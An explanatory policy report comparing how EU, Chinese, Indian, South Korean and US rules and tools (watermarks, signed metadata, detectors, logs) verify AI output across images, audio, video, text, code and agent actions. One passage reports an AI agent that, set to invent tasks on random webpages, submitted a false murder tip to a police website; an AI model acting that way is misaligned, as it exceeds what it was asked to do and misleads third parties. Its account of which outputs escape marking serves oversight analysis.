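# Why AI oversight covers images, audio and video better than text, code and agent actions

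## What it means to verify that something came from an AI

Verifying AI output means checking a claim about it, most often whether an AI system produced it, which system, and for whom. Verification became a public policy issue after 2022, when chatbots and image generators reached a mass audience. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark what their systems generate. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to the European Commission.

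Rules and tools differ by modality, the form an AI system's output takes (image, audio, video, text, code or action). AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and their actions are the steps they take on a computer, such as sending a message or filing a form. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' tagging of their AI output was limited but growing, and was most common for image models. This may be because images are easier to check than text, code or actions, though whether they are easier depends on what one is checking for.

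### One false story in four forms

Suppose someone wants a town to believe that its reservoir is poisoned. They use AI to generate a photograph of dead fish on the shore, a forty-word comment under a local news story from a supposed resident whose dog fell ill, and a short script that reposts the comment from dozens of accounts. They also have an AI agent fill in and submit a complaint on the water authority's website. An inspector receives only these four items and has no access to the accounts, the AI company or the person responsible.

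The inspector has the most evidence to work with in the photograph. The file may hold a record of its origin, the pixels may hold a hidden pattern, and the inspector can compare the scene with the real shore. A record that names an image generator is fairly good evidence of where the photograph came from. The inspector can conclude very little from a missing record, because a screenshot doesn't keep the record and some generators never add one.

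The comment isn't in a file that could carry a record of its origin. At forty words, it is also too short to hold a dependable hidden pattern. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary EU code, puts the practical minimum at 200 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The only evidence left is the wording, which a person could also have written.

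The inspector can learn more from the script than from the photograph or the comment, because reading the lines or running them on a test machine shows exactly what they do. But that doesn't establish who or what wrote them. There are few sensible ways to write a loop that posts a message, and a programmer and a language model may well arrive at the same one.

The complaint reaches the water authority as a database row containing a name, an address, a few sentences and a time. A row that an agent filled in can look just like one that a person filled in.

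On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, labelled as spam. The label had kept the tip from reaching investigators, but the police learned from Anthropic that an AI had sent it.

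### Five questions under one word

A person who wants AI output "verified" may be after any of these answers:

- Did an AI make it?
- Which system made it?
- For whom did the system make it?
- Is it true?
- Is it harmful?

Even the simplest question, whether an AI made something, has no clear yes-or-no answer, because phone cameras and spelling correctors routinely use AI. Fábrega and colleagues examined 43 bills and laws from the United States and the EU. Of these, 17 applied to content with any AI involvement, while 23 set some threshold for how much the AI had to contribute or alter. Meta faced the same problem and revised its labels after users complained that real photographs retouched with AI tools carried the same label as wholly synthetic ones, as Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) recount in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*.

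Knowing that an AI made a picture also doesn't tell us which AI made it. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper by the developers of the watermark in Google's AI-generated images, calls establishing provenance "materially different" from detecting AI content, because even a reliable detector would not necessarily establish where the content came from. Identifying the system does not identify the user either. In the Philadelphia case, the system was Anthropic's Claude, but according to Anthropic, nobody had asked for a false murder tip.

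Confirming that an AI made something does not establish whether it is true or harmful. A resident who writes poor English may use a chatbot to phrase an accurate complaint about the reservoir, and a neighbour may type a lie by hand. Truth and harm are also separate from each other, since a true statement can expose someone's home address and a false one can be an obvious joke. The Code of Practice accepts this limit for the labels it prescribes, which indicate artificial origin but not trustworthiness. Susser and colleagues note that critics go further, arguing that attention to whether AI made something distracts from which uses are legitimate and which do damage.

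Most of the claims that the tools below can check are about origin: whether an AI produced something, which AI it was, and for whom. Confirming the origin of a report that a reservoir is poisoned doesn't establish whether the report is true, so someone still has to test the water.

### The means of checking

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company plants in content as its system generates it. In text, this usually means slight biases in word choice and style, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*; in images and video, it means subtle patterns in the pixels, and in audio, patterns in the sound wave. Software built to detect the pattern searches for it and calculates how unlikely the match would be if there were no watermark. Different watermarks generally need different software, so someone checking with the wrong tool finds nothing. A match points to the system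 that planted the watermark. A video watermark can also encode which customer's account generated the video, though Susser and colleagues think this is much less realistic for text. Lawmakers use the word more loosely. Fábrega and colleagues found them applying "watermarking" to visible logos, file records and sometimes every method of tracing origin.

Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin, attached to the file but separate from its content, with a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose backers include news organisations, AI developers and social media platforms. The record can name the AI system, its maker and the time of creation. Susser and colleagues distinguish it from a watermark because editing the content should break the signature but leave a watermark intact. Anyone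 can strip off the record, so its absence is suspicious only where nearly all content, including human work, carries one.

A detector is a classifier, a program trained to sort things into classes, that judges from the content alone whether an AI made it. It needs no planted mark and no help from the AI company, so an inspector can try it on anything. It looks for flaws in the imitation of human work, but developers train their systems to make that imitation as close as they can. The drafters of the Code of Practice, who call this "forensic detection", concluded in 2026 that it was not yet mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements by itself. Official usage of "detection" also varies. The law firm Baker McKenzie, summarising guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes finding watermarks and metadata under the term.

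A provider log is the AI company's stored copy of what its system produced. A fingerprint is a condensed description of the content that still matches after moderate alteration. The inspector submits an item, and the company looks it up. Under the Code of Practice, both are optional supplements, with logs suggested for text and fingerprints for audio and pictures. A match can identify the system, and also the customer if the company has kept that link. For an agent, the equivalent is a record of the steps it took. These methods work only if the company has kept the records, which somewhat reduces its users' privacy, and if the inspector knows which company to ask.

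Investigators can examine the accounts behind the output instead of the output itself. They look at when the accounts appeared, whether their posts are coordinated, who paid for them, and where they connect from. This bears most directly on the question "for whom?", and it can succeed even if no one establishes whether an AI wrote a particular post.

Signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints work best in combination. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, compared the three and, according to Microsoft, concluded that no single method can prevent digital deception. The researchers wanted to distinguish AI-generated media from scenes captured by a camera or microphone. For a comment or a script, there is no obvious equivalent of the camera that could authenticate it at the point of origin.

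### Markable and detectable

An output is markable if it can carry a planted sign of its origin, and detectable if a checker can recognise it as AI-made without such a sign. An output can have either property without the other. A long AI-written essay has enough words to carry a watermark, but every detector may miss it. A forty-word comment that begins "As an AI language model" is immediately recognisable as AI-made but too short to mark dependably.

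An output that could carry a watermark may still not have one. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so a person running an open-weight image generator may leave the watermark out. An inspector then has to rely on a detector that works without a watermark, or on the accounts that posted the pictures. EU law uses these terms a little differently. It requires outputs to be "marked" and "detectable", and the detection tools look for the marks.

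How easily an output can be marked depends largely on its entropy, meaning how much real choice the system has at each step. Susser and colleagues rate images, audio and video as easier to mark than text, and computer code as typically harder than stories. Content also matters within a modality. *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) notes that the strength of an image watermark varies with texture, colour and fine detail.

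The boundaries between modalities are not always clear. An AI system can produce a chart by generating the pixels or by writing a program that draws it. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (Gao, Li et al., 2026) compares watermarking and detection for both routes, and adds that an agent can direct either one or mix their results with human edits. The viewer sees a picture either way, but the route matters to a checker because a watermark built into an image generator cannot appear in a chart drawn entirely by a program.

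### Error rates

Watermark software and detectors both give statistical answers, and their accuracy is described by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of AI content that a tool correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human content that it wrongly flags. If a tool flags 900 of 1,000 AI comments and 10 of 1,000 human comments, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%. Neither rate means much alone, because a tool could get a perfect true positive rate by flagging everything or a perfect false positive rate by flagging nothing. Most tools have a threshold, and setting it to catch more AI content also makes the tool flag more human content. A fair comparison between two tools or modalities therefore uses the same false positive rate for both and compares their true positive rates.

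Neither number gives the chance that a particular flagged comment came from an AI. That chance also depends on how many of the comments were AI-written, which is why even rare false alarms matter at scale. People easily misread such figures. Susser and colleagues imagine a professor who hears that a student's essay has a 68% likelihood of containing AI text and concludes too confidently that the student cheated.

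False alarm rates are easier to establish for watermarks than for detectors. A watermark's designers choose the pattern and can often calculate how rarely human work would match it by chance, whereas a detector's designers have to estimate the rate from samples. The calculation does not account for deliberate forgery. Under most current schemes, someone who obtains the secret key can add the watermark to content that the AI company never produced. When no watermark is found, the content may have come from a human, an unmarked system, or a marked system whose watermark someone removed.

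### Coverage, and what would count as a lag

Coverage is whether a rule or tool applies to a modality, and how much it requires for that modality. For rules, the scheme that Fábrega and colleagues built from their 43 documents is a usable checklist: which content a rule covers, in which uses, who must do what, by which technical means, to what standard, and with what penalty. Two rules can both mention text and differ on all of these. Twenty-two of the 43 documents included no penalty.

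The same documents show that a rule can cover AI output even when no one can verify that it came from an AI. Twenty-six of them required people who use AI to disclose it, while 14 required AI companies to build disclosures into their output. A legislature can order people to label AI-written comments even if no inspector could catch someone who failed to.

Oversight of a modality lags if there is no rule for it, or if the rule is weaker than those for other modalities, takes effect later, or isn't enforced. It also lags if the tools for it don't exist, are less accurate, or are available to few people. A difference in method alone doesn't count as a lag. Under the Code of Practice, for example, a faked video should carry a visible icon and a faked audio recording should open with a spoken notice, but the level of disclosure required is much the same.

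### The argument in four premises

The claim that oversight lags for text, code and agent actions because they are harder to verify depends on four premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Coverage is uneven: rules and tools demand more for images, audio and video than for text, code and actions. Laws, codes and products that treated all six alike, with the same starting dates and comparable enforcement, would refute this.

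2. Text, code and actions are harder to verify. Tests in which checkers caught AI text, code and actions as often as AI images, at the same false positive rate, would refute this. The tests would have to name the question and the means. A company's log might trace an agent's form to a customer faster than any watermark traces a photograph, and the premise would then fail for actions and perhaps survive for text.

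3. The difficulty of verification causes the uneven coverage. Coverage could be uneven, and text hard to verify, with no link between the two. Drafting records in which lawmakers gave other reasons would count against a link; they might have been alarmed by faked videos of candidates, say, or reluctant to regulate written speech. So would strict rules for outputs that nobody can verify, or long neglect of outputs that anyone can.

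4. The less covered outputs matter for real misuse. Incident records would refute this if they showed that people seldom use AI text, code or agents to deceive or attack, or that the AI added nothing to what those people could already do by hand. The records need careful reading, because an abuse that nobody traces to an AI does not enter them as an AI abuse.

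## What European Union law requires for each kind of output

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act imposes the same marking duty on text as on images, audio and video. The article doesn't mention source code or the actions of AI agents. Most of the differences between modalities come from two later documents on how to apply it. The Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, offers AI companies a set of technical measures. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain which outputs the duty applies to.

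Neither document has the force of law. Companies can decline to sign the Code, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as adequate. According to the European Commission, signatories can therefore rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while companies that use other methods have to show regulators that those methods are adequate. A signatory has little legal reason to adopt a measure that the Code leaves out.

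### Who has to do what

Article 50(2) applies to providers, the companies or public bodies that develop an AI system and offer it in the EU under their own name. They must mark the system's output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Under the Guidelines, marking the output doesn't satisfy this duty if no detection tool is available.

The provider's methods must also be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. This means that people should be able to understand the results, and that the tools should distinguish the system's output from other content, still do so after someone edits or attacks the output, and work with other companies' tools. The Act requires this only "as far as this is technically feasible" and allows for the limits of each type of content. A provider can therefore meet the same legal duty with a weaker watermark in text than in images.

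Article 50(4) applies to deployers, meaning the companies, public bodies and professionals that use an AI system under their own authority. They must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text. The provider's hidden mark doesn't meet this requirement, because people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without a special tool.

Private individuals are exempt from the labelling duty. The European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media in a personal capacity. If the person behind the reservoir hoax acted privately, Article 50 wouldn't oblige them to label the photograph of dead fish, but the company behind the image generator would still have had to mark it.

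Social media platforms mostly fall outside both duties. A platform that only hosts other people's content is neither the provider nor the deployer of the AI that made it, and the Guidelines only encourage it to preserve the marks. It could remove the origin record from every photograph it receives without breaching Article 50, although the largest platforms have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act to reduce the risks of deceptive content. Even for images, then, the marking rules do more to ensure that content is marked when it is made than to ensure that the marks reach viewers.

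### Two marks in a file, one in loose text

The Guidelines define each modality by how people perceive it. People see images, hear audio and watch video, while text consists of characters or numbers that they can read and understand. Virtual reality counts as video. Work that mixes human and AI material is also in scope, unless the AI made only minor edits.

The Code of Practice requires two layers of marking for images, audio, video and text inside a file, because no single technique yet meets all four quality requirements. One layer is signed metadata that records whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated, and the other is a watermark. The metadata need not name the AI system or its maker, but the signature should let a checker confirm which provider signed it.

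Under the Guidelines, the marking duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. Anthropic has announced that the watermark in text from future Claude models will carry no identifying information. EU marking can therefore show that an AI made something, and usually whose AI it was, but it isn't designed to identify the user.

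The Code treats text in a structured file, such as a PDF or a Word document, differently from free-form text, such as a chat message or the words on a website. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. The watermark is mandatory for text of 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) or more, although the drafters accept that it may be less reliable at that length than in a very long text. They expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

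The threshold applies only to watermarks. A hundred-word statement that a chatbot exports as a PDF still needs signed metadata, but the same statement shown in a chat window needs no mark.

The Act has no minimum length for text. The Guidelines exclude short sequences of letters, numbers or symbols, but their examples include single words, image captions and button labels. The forty-word comment about the reservoir is longer than any of these, so it is probably within the law's scope, yet a provider that follows the Code doesn't mark it. A log of the provider's outputs could still identify the comment, but logging is optional, and under the Code it can't replace watermarking for longer texts.

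Access to the detection tools also differs by kind of output. If the general public may come across a system's output, the provider must normally let the public check it for free, though a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if its tool is costly to run. But for watermarks in free-form text, the Code lets providers restrict the tool to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups. The drafters worry that weak text watermarks may give misleading results, and the restriction is meant to last only until better methods arrive. Until then, a newspaper's readers could check a suspicious photograph themselves but might have to ask the newspaper to check a long anonymous post.

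It is hard to tell from the rules how much weaker a text watermark may be. The Code sets no maximum error rate for any modality. Providers must measure their error rates on varied samples, but they may use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They must also test whether detection survives ordinary changes, including cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning for pictures, and word swaps, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back for text. The tests are about equally demanding as written, but they all apply only "to the extent technically feasible", which excuses more where the technique is weaker.

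### What falls outside the marking duty

Source code is the largest exclusion by modality. Paragraph 68 of the Guidelines excludes anything written for a computer to run or process, even if it consists of text characters. This includes scripts, database queries, configuration files and the markup behind web pages. The exclusion may also cover comments in ordinary language if they form an integral part of the code. The script that reposts the reservoir comment from dozens of accounts therefore needs no mark, however long it is.

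The boundary is less clear for web pages. Markup languages are on the excluded list, but the Code of Practice uses HTML files, which are written in a markup language, as an example of text that needs both metadata and a watermark. The most likely reading is that the duty covers the words a visitor reads and not the tags around them.

AI agents are not exempt as such. If an agent writes a report or makes a picture for people to look at, the provider must mark it like any other output. Paragraph 63 of the Guidelines excludes two other things that agents produce:

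- intermediate processing, such as reasoning steps and chain of thought (the working that a model writes out on the way to an answer);
- actions that people are not meant to perceive directly, such as a web request or a browser action.

Paragraph 68 also excludes machine-to-machine output, such as messages between agents, provided that software processes it automatically and no person is exposed to it.

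In the reservoir complaint, opening the water authority's website, filling in the boxes and pressing "submit" are browser actions, so these rules don't require them to be marked. The law probably covers the sentences in the form, because they are text for a clerk to read, but they are too short for the Code to require a watermark. The complaint can therefore lawfully arrive with no sign of its origin. Separately, Article 50(1) requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, including an agent.

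In paragraph 67, the Commission bases these exclusions on the purpose of the marking duty, which is to help people distinguish AI content, and so to limit deception and manipulation and protect trust in information. The duty doesn't target content that is unrelated to that aim and that either can't be perceived by people or isn't meant to be "interpreted, verified or acted upon by natural persons".

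That reason fits traffic between machines well, but it fits source code less well because programmers read, check and act on code that other people send them. Someone deciding whether to accept a stranger's contribution to a software project may well want to know if an AI wrote it. Under the Guidelines, however, the code's purpose is decisive, and that purpose is to run on a computer.

Other exclusions depend on how people use an output, and these apply to images and video too. Provisional material inside a film, game or advertising production needs no mark until the final version. A company can leave strictly technical output unmarked if only a limited, predefined group of professionals will see it and safeguards keep it inside the organisation. Game and virtual reality scenes that vanish as soon as the player has seen them may be exempt if marking isn't feasible and the player knows an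 AI is generating them. For a closed product such as a car's navigation system, metadata alone can be enough.

The Act also exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the user's input from marking. For pictures, the Guidelines' examples include removing red-eye, making small colour corrections and blurring faces. For text, they include correcting grammar and translating. Summaries and substantial rewrites still need a mark. If someone writes a false story without AI and then has an AI translate it into twenty languages, the provider may therefore have no duty to mark any of the translations.

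### How source code went from open question to exclusion

The *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) treated software code as a specific type of AI-generated text that might need marking, and asked for advice on "feasible approaches to marking AI-generated software code". It also asked for advice on very short texts, where marking could greatly reduce quality or usefulness, and on whether its measures suited "agentic AI". It left the Commission, which was preparing its Guidelines in parallel, to answer questions about the scope of the law's definitions and exceptions.

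The final Code adopted the 200-token threshold for short text but included no specific measure for source code or agent actions. About six weeks later, the Guidelines excluded code from the duty entirely, along with agent actions that people aren't meant to perceive. The drafters had asked how to mark code, but the Commission's published reason for the exclusions was the purpose of the law, not the technical difficulty the drafters had raised. This matters for the third premise, that difficulty caused the gaps.

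Some of the Code's provisions for free-form text also became weaker between the drafts. Bontcheva and colleagues had proposed a "provenance certificate", a digitally signed document that would accompany text and other content unable to carry metadata securely. A company publishing a chatbot's answer could have used one to prove where the answer came from. The first draft also required logs or fingerprints where the other marks were not enough. The final Code dropped the certificate and made logs and fingerprints optional.

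The drafters also relaxed some rules for other kinds of output. The second draft, from March 2026, required a publicly readable watermark in images, audio and video, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). In the final version, such a watermark is one of several ways providers can make their detection tools work together.

### Labels that people can see or hear

The Act gives deployers different duties for different kinds of output. Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Text therefore cannot qualify. A political consultancy that uses AI to clone a mayor's voice announcing that the reservoir is poisoned has made a deepfake, but one that uses AI to write a false statement in the mayor's name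 has not.

A narrower rule applies to text. A deployer must disclose that text is AI-generated or manipulated if it publishes the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission interprets such matters broadly, to include politics, public health, the environment, consumer safety, and economic or scientific developments of public concern. The rule sets no minimum length, so if the consultancy posted AI-written warnings of forty words each, it might well have to label them. The AI company, however, need not have embedded any mark that could identify an unlabelled warning as AI-written.

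The duty to label text does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission describes human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the substance. A spelling check is not enough for either. Deployers that sign the Code must identify who holds editorial responsibility and document their review process, but Freshfields notes that they needn't record each review. An outsider can't tell whether someone properly reviewed an unlabelled article or the publisher ignored the rule.

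Deepfakes have no equivalent exception. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI-written article about a minister next to a realistic AI-made picture of the minister at an event that never happened. If an editor checks both and the newspaper takes responsibility for them, only the picture needs a label. If a work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, a deepfake in it must still be disclosed, but this can be done in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The editor's review doesn't remove the article's hidden watermark, because the AI provider was responsible for marking the text.

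### Dates, fines and signatories

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. For systems already on the market by then, a later amendment gave providers until 2 December to comply with the marking and detection duty. Deployers had no such grace period, though they needn't label content from before August. Under the Code of Practice, signatories must make their watermark detection tools work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared detector or a readable signpost in the content that shows which tool to use. Metadata already has common standards, whereas each company's watermark generally needs its own tool.

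Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the ceiling is the same for every modality the article covers. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission, its AI Office handles systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Until 2 December the marking duty applied only to systems that had entered the market since August, so regulators have had little time to enforce it in full.

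The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories has grown since July to 95 organisations for the Code's provider section and 192 for its deployer section, with some signing both. Providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with the image company Black Forest Labs and the video company Synthesia. The list doesn't include xAI, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney or DeepSeek. The law still applies to these companies if they offer generative AI in the EU. They may comply in other ways, but they may face more requests for information than signatories do. Midjourney is best known for images, so companies that generate text are not the only ones missing from the list.

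The law is nevertheless changing what companies do with text. Anthropic says that it will watermark text from future Claude models because of the AI Act, and that several other major providers are making the same change.

The table shows the duties of providers and deployers that follow the Code. It omits the exceptions for editing, industrial use and closed products.

| Output | Marking by the provider | Access to the detection tool | Label by the deployer |
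|---|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Signed metadata and a watermark | Anyone who may see or hear the content | Required for deepfakes |
| Text in a file, 200 tokens or more | Signed metadata and a watermark | Anyone who may read the content | Required for public-interest text, unless reviewed under editorial responsibility |
| Text in a file, under 200 tokens | Signed metadata | Anyone who may read the content | Required for public-interest text, unless reviewed under editorial responsibility |
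| Free-form text, 200 tokens or more | Watermark | Provider may limit access to verified experts | Required for public-interest text, unless reviewed under editorial responsibility |
| Free-form text, under 200 tokens | None | None required | Required for public-interest text, unless reviewed under editorial responsibility |
| Source code | None | None required | None |
| Reasoning steps and machine-to-machine messages that no person sees | None | None required | None |
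| Agent actions, such as a web request | None | None required | None |

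## What other governments and the marking industry cover

Governments outside the EU treat AI-written text in very different ways. China requires visible labels on it, while India removed it from its labelling rules before they took effect. South Korea's rules cover text but require a clearer notice for realistic audio, images and video. The United States has no federal labelling law, and its main federal law on deepfakes covers only intimate images and video. None of the four countries specifies a method for marking source code or the actions of AI agents.

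### China's labels for text

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. They cover text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and "other information" that AI generates. Providers must add explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are stored in a file's data where people don't normally notice them.

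The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a mandatory national standard, contains the detailed labelling rules. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* provides an English translation. A visible label on text can be a phrase such as "AI generated" or a small raised "AI", like a trademark symbol. It can go at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle, in a clear font and colour.

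The requirements for images, video and audio are similar but more exact. An image must have a label at an edge or corner, in letters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. A video must open with a label of the same relative size, shown for at least two seconds. An audio recording needs a spoken notice or a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

The visible label is compulsory for services that might confuse or mislead the public. The standard's examples include chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person, image and video generators, voice cloning, music generators, and any other service that generates or significantly alters content.

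Neither document sets a minimum length for text. The provider of a chatbot that wrote the forty-word comment about the reservoir would have to label it, whereas a provider following the EU's Code of Practice wouldn't have to mark it. But for text, the Chinese label can be a notice beside the answer or elsewhere in the chat window instead of part of the comment. The Measures don't allow this for images, which need the label in the picture itself.

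The hidden label is a metadata field called "AIGC". It records:

- whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated;
- the name or code of the company that generated it;
- a unique number that the company assigned to the item;
- the name or code of the platform that distributed it, with that platform's own number for the item.

The Chinese standard's metadata is in one respect more informative than the EU's, which need not name the AI system or its maker. But it is less secure, because the standard only reserves a space for the cryptographic signature that the EU's Code requires.

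Technical instructions for text came later than those for images, audio and video. The standard gives sample metadata for an image, an audio recording and a video, but not for a document. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Text Content* records that TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, adopted a guide for text files on 28 August 2025, four days before the rules took effect. It was one of six guides, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025). The others covered metadata for images, audio and video, ways to protect the metadata, and a framework for detection.

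China encourages watermarks but doesn't require them for any modality. It requires a visible label and a metadata record for a photograph, but only a visible label for a chat answer, because the answer isn't in a file. Under the EU's Code, long chat answers need a hidden watermark but not a visible label.

### What survives copying

If a Chinese service lets people download, copy or export AI content, the files must contain the visible label. A report that a chatbot exports as a document therefore carries the label in its text and the record in its metadata.

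The rule is harder to apply to a "copy" button in a chat window. It covers a copying function, which one translation renders as "reproducing" and Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* renders as "copying". But the label has to be in "the files", and text on a clipboard isn't a file. A company that reads the rule narrowly might therefore leave copied text unlabelled, though a cautious one might add "AI generated" to it.

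If someone pastes the reservoir comment into the box under a news story, no metadata goes with it. If the chatbot put the label in the answer itself, the label is ordinary text that the person can quickly delete. If the label was a notice in the chat window, it was never part of the text. Removing a label from a photograph takes more effort, because someone has to crop the picture or paint over the label.

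Chinese law puts duties on the person who pastes the comment. Users must declare AI content when they publish it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter or conceal a label. The duty to declare has no stated exception for private individuals or for text that an editor has reviewed, unlike the EU's labelling duty. A user can ask the provider for output without a visible label. The provider may agree if its service agreement makes the user's labelling duties clear, and it must then keep logs for at least six months. Those logs could help investigators trace an unlabelled comment.

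Platforms must also label content, and the wording depends on the evidence. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers that it is. If there is no such metadata but the user declares the content AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers that it may be. If the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it must tell viewers that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. A pasted comment carries no such metadata, so the platform has to rely on the user's declaration or on signs of AI in the text itself.

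China's labelling system doesn't oblige platforms to detect AI content, because their ability to recognise it is limited, according to Yu Yonghe, who heads a technical bureau at the Cyberspace Administration of China. Yu explained this in a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. An AI-generated comment that is unlabelled and undeclared can therefore appear without any notice, and so can a photograph stripped of both its labels.

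Yu also gave practical reasons for the other choices. Labels interrupt reading and listening more than looking at a picture, so the designers made them small for text and short for audio. They preferred metadata to watermarks because watermarking, in any modality, is too complex for many small and medium-sized websites.

According to Yu's preliminary figures, after four months the main AI services had labelled more than 150 billion items, including text, and had given users more than 1 billion labelled files. That is roughly 150 items per file, which suggests that most of the labelled output was shown inside an app and marked mainly by the visible label. Platforms such as Douyin and Weibo had added notices to more than 220 million items. Yu didn't break down any of these totals by modality, so it isn't clear from them how many AI-written posts got a notice. In an official survey a month after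 the rules began, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels, but the survey didn't measure how much AI content went unlabelled.

Source code might count as text or as "other information", but the standard has no labelling method for it. For agents, Yu said only that officials would study and draft practical guidelines. China's rules therefore treat text, images, audio and video almost equally, but do not extend that treatment to code and agent actions.

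### How India dropped text

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published draft labelling rules in October 2025. AI-generated text on its own could have fallen within the draft's definition, according to the law firm CMS INDUSLAW's *AI And Accountability* (2026). The final rules, which MeitY issued on 10 February 2026 and brought into force ten days later, apply only to "audio, visual or audio-visual information". In its FAQ on the rules, the ministry confirms that text on its own is outside the definition.

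For pictures and sound, the definition is also narrower than China's. According to the government-run site Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, the content must appear real and depict a person or event in a way that people are likely to mistake for the real thing. The faked photograph of dead fish would probably qualify, but an obvious cartoon of the same scene would not.

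Online services that help people create or share content that does qualify must ensure that it carries a prominent label, along with permanent metadata and a unique identifier where technically feasible. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of questions and answers, gives an option to "export without metadata" as an example of a function that services may not offer. In China, by contrast, a user can ask for a copy without the visible label.

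India requires the largest social media platforms to ask users whether a post, such as a photograph, is synthetic and to check the answer by technical means before publishing it. China doesn't require this check. A platform that knowingly allows content that breaks India's rules may lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. The rules don't require a declaration or a label for written comments.

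The rules can still cover words that appear in an image. The ministry's examples of prohibited synthetic content include fabricated identity cards, certificates and official letters. An AI-generated image of a letter from the water authority could therefore fall under the rules, but the same words typed into a post would not.

False or harmful text may still be unlawful in India under other legislation, CMS INDUSLAW notes. Platforms must remove unlawful information within three hours of a court order or a formal government notice, whether or not an AI wrote it. India regulates text by its content and effects, and uses proof of AI origin mainly for pictures and sound.

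The law firm attributes the narrower definition to the ministry's focus on deepfakes. In its criticism of the final rules, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, cited AI-generated text as a case without standardised techniques, even though the rules don't require labels on text. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a junior minister listed synthetic text alongside audio and video among the threats from deepfakes. Yet a later proposal to tighten the labels, described in Chambers' *India tightens oversight on AI-generated content under IT Rules*, concerned visual content. It would require the label to stay visible while the content is displayed.

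### South Korea and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It defines generative AI as systems that produce text, sound, pictures, video and other outputs. Under Article 31, businesses that offer such systems, including those that generate text, must tell users in advance that a product uses AI and must label what it generates.

The same article also requires businesses to give notice of, or label, sound, images and video that are hard to distinguish from reality, in a way that users can clearly recognise. This rule would cover a cloned voice of the mayor. For ordinary output, the decree that implements the Act also accepts a machine-readable label, as long as the business tells the user at least once that an AI made the content. A chatbot company could therefore notify the person who requested the reservoir comment and put only a hidden mark in the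 text, so readers of the news site would not see a label.

The Act's duties apply to AI businesses, not to people who only use the systems' output. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year for fines, so enforcement has barely begun for any type of output.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, covers only intimate images of identifiable people published without their consent, including "digital forgeries" made with AI or other software. Knowingly publishing such images is a crime under the Act. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted.

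Every part of the definition requires a "visual depiction", so the Act covers photographs and video but not a cloned voice or a sexual story about a real person. It does not require a label, watermark or metadata. Platforms do not have to establish whether AI was involved, because the removal duty applies to authentic images as well as forged ones. The Act is therefore evidence that lawmakers gave priority to visual abuse, but not that they did so because visual content is easier to trace.

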